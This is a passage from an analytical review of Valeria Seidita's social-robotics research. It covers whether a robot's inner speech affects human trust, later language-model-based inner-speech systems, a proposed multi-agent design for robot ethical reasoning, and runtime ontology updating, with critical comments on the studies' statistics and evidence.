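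| Trust (0–100) | 65.58, 74.48 | 67.78, 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Anthropomorphism (human-likeness) | 2.67, 3.28 | 2.78, 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Animacy (seeming alive) | 3.20, 3.76 | 3.46, 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeability | 4.07, 4.29 | 4.03, 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.89, 4.18 | 4.16, 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Perceived safety | 3.91, 3.97 | 3.98, 3.98 | 0.81 |

Trust rose by 8.91 points among people who met a Pepper robot with inner speech and by 8.63 among those who met one without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (interaction F = 0.01, p = 0.94). How much people talked to themselves in daily life made no difference either. These results justify the caution in the first report.

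The study was too small to detect a modest effect of inner speech on trust, though a large effect is unlikely. Individual changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 10 points or more. With groups of this size, the reported figures are compatible with a true advantage or disadvantage of about six points for inner speech.

The results for animacy and intelligence are more encouraging for the group's idea, but I would not rely on them much. Pipitone and colleagues tested six outcomes. If inner speech had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one reaching p = 0.05 would still be about one in four. The chance of two doing so would be only about 3 per cent, but ratings of the same robot by the same people are hardly independent. A standard correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, and neither result meets that threshold. The inner-speech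 group also started lower on both scales, which left its ratings more room to rise, and part of the difference in intelligence ratings comes from a small fall in the control group.

### Who was in each group

The control group was small because many of its members dropped out after the first questionnaire. If those who left were less enthusiastic about robots, the remaining controls would have been readier to trust one, and the comparison would hide a benefit of inner speech. The dropouts might instead have been busy students with no views on robots. The reason they left is unclear from the report. The remaining inner-speech participants were also older, with an average age of 26.8 compared with 21.8 for the controls, and were almost evenly split between men and women, while 13 of the 18 controls were men.

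The 2023 report describes the participants as randomly assigned to the two groups, but in 2021 the researchers had already tested 27 people in the inner-speech condition and had not yet recruited any controls. If those 27 are among the 33 in the 2023 inner-speech group, as the similar scores suggest, then most of that group took part before there was a control group. That would explain the differences in age and sex between the groups, and might explain some of the differences in their ratings.

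Pipitone and colleagues suggested that the novelty of Pepper may have masked a smaller effect of inner speech on trust, since none of the participants had met a robot in person before. This would explain why trust rose so much in both groups, as participants had never dealt with a robot when they filled in the first questionnaire. It explains less well why the same people did notice a difference in how alive and intelligent the robot seemed. Repeated sessions would be needed to find out whether an effect on trust appears once the novelty wears off.

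Their other reason, which I find more convincing, was that nothing was at stake. They adopted a definition of trust that involves uncertainty and vulnerability, and dragging a picture of a fork to the wrong side of a plate does not make a person very vulnerable. They proposed adding competition to the task in future.

Neither report could have shown whether people's trust was calibrated, because the questionnaire measures only how much people trust a robot. To judge calibration, the researchers would have had to make Pepper give wrong advice about the etiquette some of the time, and record whether people followed the good advice and rejected the bad.

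### An unexplained difference between the reports

The inner-speech group's average trust in Pepper afterwards is 68.91 in the first report and 74.48 in the second. The second group has six more people, which would naturally change the average somewhat, but not this much. If the original 27 were all among the 33, the six new participants would have to average about 99.5 out of 100.

The reported standard deviation rules this out. Six scores that high would make it at least 13.5 for the whole group, but the 2023 report gives 10.16.

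The 33 were probably not mostly different people, because the trust scores before the session are almost the same in both reports (65.70 and 65.58), and so are the later scores for the other five qualities (for example, 3.78 and 3.76 for animacy). A change in how the researchers scored the questionnaire is also unlikely, since it should have moved the earlier trust scores too. A misprint in the first report is unlikely as well, because a rise of 3.21 points fits the test result printed beside it. That table does contain at least one error, though, since it marks the change in likeability as significant with a t of 1.40, which is too low.

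Pipitone and colleagues do not mention the difference, but the conclusion about trust depends on the later figure. If the inner-speech group had gained only about three points while the controls gained 8.63, the robot's self-talk would look like a drawback. The original scores would probably resolve the discrepancy, and according to the 2023 report, the data are available on reasonable request.

### Later studies

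Researchers in Naples tested the claim about transparency separately. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had 108 people watch over a video link as a Furhat, a robot with an animated face, learned to move two cubes between three pillars. Depending on the group, the robot commented on its progress, showed emotions on its face, or did both. Participants pressed a button when they thought it had learned the task. The robot was more transparent when it used inner speech, but the listed measures did not include trust. Its phrases were scripted, as Pepper's were, but unlike Pepper's they carried information about how the learning was going, because the program chose between lines such as "I am getting better" according to the gap between the reward the robot expected and the one it got.

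In January 2026, Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella at Palermo returned to the table-setting task with a robot that generated its own speech. *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion* (2026) describes how the robot uses inner speech to evaluate a situation and arrive at an emotion. Seidita was not involved. When a partner says "take the plate", the program finds related concepts in an ontology, speaks them, treats those words as new input and searches again until it finds nothing new. The speech is less charming than the scripted Pepper's ("Request for action take plate with position left box"), but it affects what the robot does. If the partner harshly asks for a bread plate to go where the water glass belongs, the program assigns the robot moderate annoyance. People watched scenes of the robot and judged its emotional behaviour, to test whether they could interpret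 it. The study was not about trust. According to its introduction, earlier work had shown that inner speech improves human trust, but the controlled Pepper study did not find this.

Seidita's later work on inner speech uses large language models. With Valerio Belcamino, Chella and colleagues in Genoa, she helped build a Pepper robot that gives dietary advice (Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues, 2025, *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*). A language model writes the inner speech as a series of notes, in which it checks whether a request contains everything the robot needs. If somebody asks to be added to the system and gives only a name, the robot asks for the other details it needs.

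To test whether people could understand these notes, the researchers gave samples to 14 participants and asked them to work out what the user had wanted and what the robot was going to do. The average score was 2.81 out of 3. The lowest-scoring sample, at 2.00, came from a user who changed the subject halfway through. This is good evidence that people can follow generated inner speech when it is written down. Belcamino and colleagues also wrote that their approach strengthens trust, but they left measuring trust to a future study. They described animacy and intelligence as qualities that underpin trust, citing the 2023 experiment, in which ratings of both shifted without a matching difference in trust.

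JANUS, the successor to this system, no longer depends on anyone hearing the inner speech. In *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*, Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2026) use inner speech mainly as an internal check, again written by a language model, on whether the robot should go ahead, ask a question, change topic or refuse. The check correctly identified whether a request was complete in all 40 test cases. A separate module then writes what the person hears and must base its claims on what the system has retrieved or remembered. Belcamino and colleagues separated the two because a model that decides and explains in one step can produce a fluent explanation that does not match what it did.

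Belcamino and colleagues tested JANUS one module at a time, without a physical robot, and left its effect on trust for later work. They also asked people to rate its texts from 1 to 5. Inner speech scored 3.89 for clarity and 3.61 for how well it helped people understand the system's behaviour, compared with 4.53 and 4.37 for outer speech. These results go against the hope in 2021 that people would understand a robot better by hearing its inner speech. The researchers concluded that a robot's inner speech probably needs translating before anyone else hears it.

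## Robots in situations their designers did not foresee

The NAO with the box could explain only the failures that its programmers had thought of. Two of Seidita's later proposals try to overcome that limit. One, from 2023, is for robots that face an ethical problem nobody planned for, and the other, from April 2026, is for robots that encounter an object missing from their ontology.

### Why fixed laws are not enough

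Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Seidita and Chella (2023), in *Explainability and self-disclosure for robot ethical introspection*, accepted the laws as a foundation but thought them insufficient for robots that adapt and act on their own initiative. In a team, a robot's choice of action also depends on who else is there, what they know and what they can do.

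One of their concerns is patient privacy. Suppose a doctor asks a hospital robot to read out a patient's test results while a visitor sits by the bed. A good nurse would hesitate, but under Asimov's laws the robot should probably obey, because the doctor has given an order and reading out the results injures nobody physically.

Seidita and Chella set two requirements for such a robot. It should make decisions that fit the ethical standards of the society where it works, and it should explain its reasons to build trust and influence people's decisions. The second requirement goes further than the NAO's message about its battery, because the robot's explanation should make the doctor reconsider.

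### Practical wisdom in a machine

For the ethics, they drew on John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University in California. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins describes phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, as skill in using practical reasoning to handle the ethics of social situations. Most people have it but need practice to master it.

Sullins (2020), in *Artificial Phronēsis*, asked whether anyone can program a machine with a functional equivalent of phronesis, or practical wisdom. This artificial phronesis would do the same job without reproducing everything that classical ethics or neuroscience might find in the human kind. Sullins took no position on whether machines will ever achieve it, but argued that they must do so to be moral agents on a par with people.

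Sullins also argued that ethical decisions do not always reduce to a rule of the form "in situation x, do y". They depend on the agent's habits and practice, and on a full analysis of the problem and its possible consequences. He therefore proposed a system of two agents, one to classify the problem and one to look for similar cases. Seidita and Chella added a third agent for planning. They chose BDI agents because these already decide how to turn intentions into actions within the limits of their surroundings. In earlier work with Pipitone and Lanza, they surveyed approaches to robot ethics and outlined a possible BDI version of artificial phronesis.

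Seidita and Chella mention a robot that suggests an action to a doctor and justifies it on ethical grounds, but they do not work through an example. Their cycle might run as follows on a hospital ward.

1. The problem classification agent examines the situation and extracts its main features, such as context and urgency. Here, the results are private, a third person can hear them, and nothing has to happen this minute.
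2. The case analysis agent uses this description to search a repository of earlier problems, and it can also consult people. It might find one case in which a relative overheard a diagnosis, and another in which the patient had asked a relative to stay and listen.
3. The two cases differ in something the description left out, namely whether the patient agreed. The classification agent restates the problem to include this, and the two agents continue until they agree on the context.
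4. The planner selects a plan, which it may simulate before acting. The robot could suggest that the doctor ask the patient first, and explain that the results are private and that nobody has checked whether the patient wants the visitor to hear them.
5. The doctor's response creates a new situation, and the cycle starts again. The robot's action receives positive or negative feedback, depending on whether it brought the goal closer.

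The feedback in the last step is a weak point. If the goal is to inform the doctor, reading the results aloud achieves it. The feedback would teach the robot discretion only if somebody had already made the patient's privacy part of the goal. The first requirement also depends heavily on the repository, because the stored cases largely determine which society's standards the robot applies. Seidita and Chella do not specify who would choose these cases.

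Each agent performs the "ethical introspection" of the title internally, using the *rehearsal* function. When an action involves ethical norms, Seidita and Chella call the revised beliefs the result of ethical introspection. The mechanism is therefore much the same as in the agent that set the table, except that the agent now also reasons about norms.

Their paper describes ongoing work and reports no evaluation. In the abstract, the two researchers mention robots they built, but in the text they call the model an initial hypothesis. They do not describe any robot facing a dilemma, or any doctor or ethicist judging what a robot proposed.

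### Whether the stated reason is the real one

People often give reasons that had little influence on what they did, and a sincere reason can still be a bad one. Both problems matter more when a robot gives its reasons partly to influence a doctor.

The design answers the worry about insincere reasons fairly well, because each agent, like the NAO, explains an action from the same beliefs and capabilities that it uses to decide whether and how to act. The answer is less complete with three agents, since the planner could truthfully report that the results were private when the decision had depended on one odd case that the case analysis agent had found. To explain the decision fully to the doctor, each agent would have to pass on its reasons along with its conclusions. Seidita and Chella want every agent to disclose its reasoning, so their design allows this, but they do not explain how to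 combine three sets of reasons into something a doctor could follow at a bedside.

There is less protection against bad reasons. The robot can look up precedents and ask people, and the doctor can reject a reason after hearing it. These checks make a poor reason easier to catch but do not improve it. A robot with poor judgement could still be useful, because even a suggestion the doctor thinks is silly draws attention to the visitor. Sullins (2023), in *In Inner Dialog and Social Robots*, argued that access to a robot's inner dialogue can make people aware that an ethical problem exists.

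Groff and Symons (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, arguing that an artificial system cannot have phronesis because exercising it is not a matter of following rules or generalising. Sullins can reply that he asks only for a functional equivalent. This reply seems good enough for a robot that alerts a doctor and leaves the decision to her, but less convincing for one that has to decide alone. The objection also applies to the search for similar cases, which is a way of generalising from precedent. In an unforeseen situation, the nearest precedent may be the wrong one to follow, and recognising this is a large part of what people mean by practical wisdom.

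### Adding to an ontology while the robot runs

A robot also has to know what is in the room before it can reason about what to do there. Designers usually build, fill and check a robot's ontology before the robot starts work, and the ontology gradually stops matching the robot's surroundings. In *A Methodological Framework for Runtime Ontology Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, Seidita, Mosca and Chella (2026) proposed a way to update the ontology during operation. Seidita conceived the method and Lucrezia Mosca wrote the software.

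In one example, a Tiago Pro, a mobile robot with arms, helps teachers and students move things around a conservatory classroom. Its initial ontology includes furniture and writing surfaces but no musical instruments. The robot first comes across a piano and then, on a second survey of the room, a violin.

| Stage | Piano | Violin |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The vision software reports an object named "piano", of the class "musical instrument", with its colour, position and possible uses | It reports a violin of the same class |
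| Interpretation | A language model turns the report into candidate facts, for example that the piano can be played | It does the same for the violin |
| Comparison with the ontology | The class does not exist | The class exists, but it contains no violin |
| Update | The program creates the class and adds the piano as its first member | The program adds the violin and leaves the classes alone |

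An update therefore starts when the robot observes something that its ontology lacks, either a new kind of thing or a new example of a known kind. Distinguishing the two avoids adding a new class to the ontology for every object. The robot observes the room when its task requires it, not continuously.

Each candidate fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "piano, can be played, true". The language model only proposes triples and never writes to the ontology. A separate rule-based program finds the gap and decides what to add. It fixes names that contain stray spaces, start with a number or use a reserved word. It also makes sure values have the right type, keeps inverse relations consistent (if the robot moves a chair, the chair is moved by the robot) and checks that the new entry is compatible with the rest of the ontology.

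These are sensible precautions against malformed entries, but they do little against false ones. "The fork is a piece of furniture" is well formed, and a robot in the group's earlier trial acted on that mistake. Seidita and colleagues write that the interpretation stage also filters out implausible readings, without explaining how. The vision software gives each object a confidence score, but the checks they describe do not use it. The method is meant to work without manual intervention, so the robot does not ask a person, who might have noticed the error.

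The triples about possible uses also record only what a robot or person can do with an object. For example, a robot could learn from them that a patient's diary can be read, but not whether it should read the diary. That judgement would have to come from something like the 2023 design.

### What the ontology tests measured

The researchers tested the method in the laboratory on two scenarios, one with a new instrument of a known kind and one with a device that fitted no existing concept. They report that the system chose the right kind of update in both. They presented the trials as a check that the mechanism works, and did not measure speed or compare the method with others.

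They then queried the stored knowledge 100 times to check whether an object had a certain possible use. The knowledge base contained the answer in only 50 of these cases. The system found 46 of the 50 stored facts and never reported a fact that was not there, for an overall accuracy of 96 per cent.

That figure measures only retrieval, not how often the vision software recognises an object or the language model describes it correctly, and a false belief is most likely to enter at those two stages. The four misses are also odd, because the lookup is deterministic and if it misses a stored fact once, it will presumably miss it every time. The paper does not explain what caused them.

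The absence of false positives is more reassuring, because a robot that invents a fact may attempt something impossible, whereas overlooking one may lead it to refuse a task it could do. Seidita and colleagues overstated the result when they concluded that the system does not make decisions based on knowledge it lacks. If the 50 cases were a fair sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the lookups did not involve any decisions. The reasoning component was not active in the laboratory scenarios either, so it is still unknown whether a robot behaves better after an update. The researchers plan to connect the method to their earlier reasoning software.

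### Published views

The evidence for Seidita's wider views comes from her papers. She does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on the risks of more advanced AI. The University of Palermo's list of its engineering department's public events for 2025 includes her once, with Liliana Lo Presti and Giuseppe Mazzola, for an October seminar on libraries and AI, but does not record what she said.

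Her fullest statement is *Robotics and AI for social justice* (Seidita, Bongiorno and colleagues, 2025), an essay she wrote with Chella and five other colleagues at Palermo and published in a journal of moral philosophy. They argue that a robot's explanations can increase trust only if people can understand and verify its reasons. This standard is stricter than that of the 2019 trust model, which did not require anyone to check the robot's justification.

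They apply the same standard to language models. They welcome these models as a way to make conversation with a robot more natural and its ethical reasoning easier to follow, but warn of unpredictable answers, bias and unreliable information. In their view, a machine's ethical reflection cannot rest on "statistically probable answers" and needs structured principles that people can verify. The 2026 ontology method similarly uses explicit rules to decide on a language model's proposals.

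They also want a robot that can revise its values to suit the situation, but verifying a robot's principles is of little use if the robot later changes them. A robot might keep some principles fixed and adjust how it applies them, but the essay does not separate the fixed part from the adjustable one. It also raises but does not answer the questions of how far robots should negotiate ethical solutions among themselves and when people may delegate ethical judgement to a machine.

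Seidita and colleagues want care robots to strengthen human relationships rather than replace them. They think machines could help older people stay in their own homes and relieve hospital staff of paperwork and heavy physical work. They also write that technology is not neutral, and that bias, loss of privacy and algorithmic surveillance could turn these tools into instruments of control.

The essay's most unusual example is a theatre workshop with a middle-school class in the researchers' city. The pupils wrote a play about bullying in which a robot could make friends only with an autistic child and a newcomer from another school, and the bullies changed their minds at the end. The researchers report that the pupils came to see difference as a resource, but they mention no measurements of attitudes before or after, so this is their impression of the class. They partly credit the robot's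 lack of prejudice, which is a surprising assumption because the essay also warns about biased AI.
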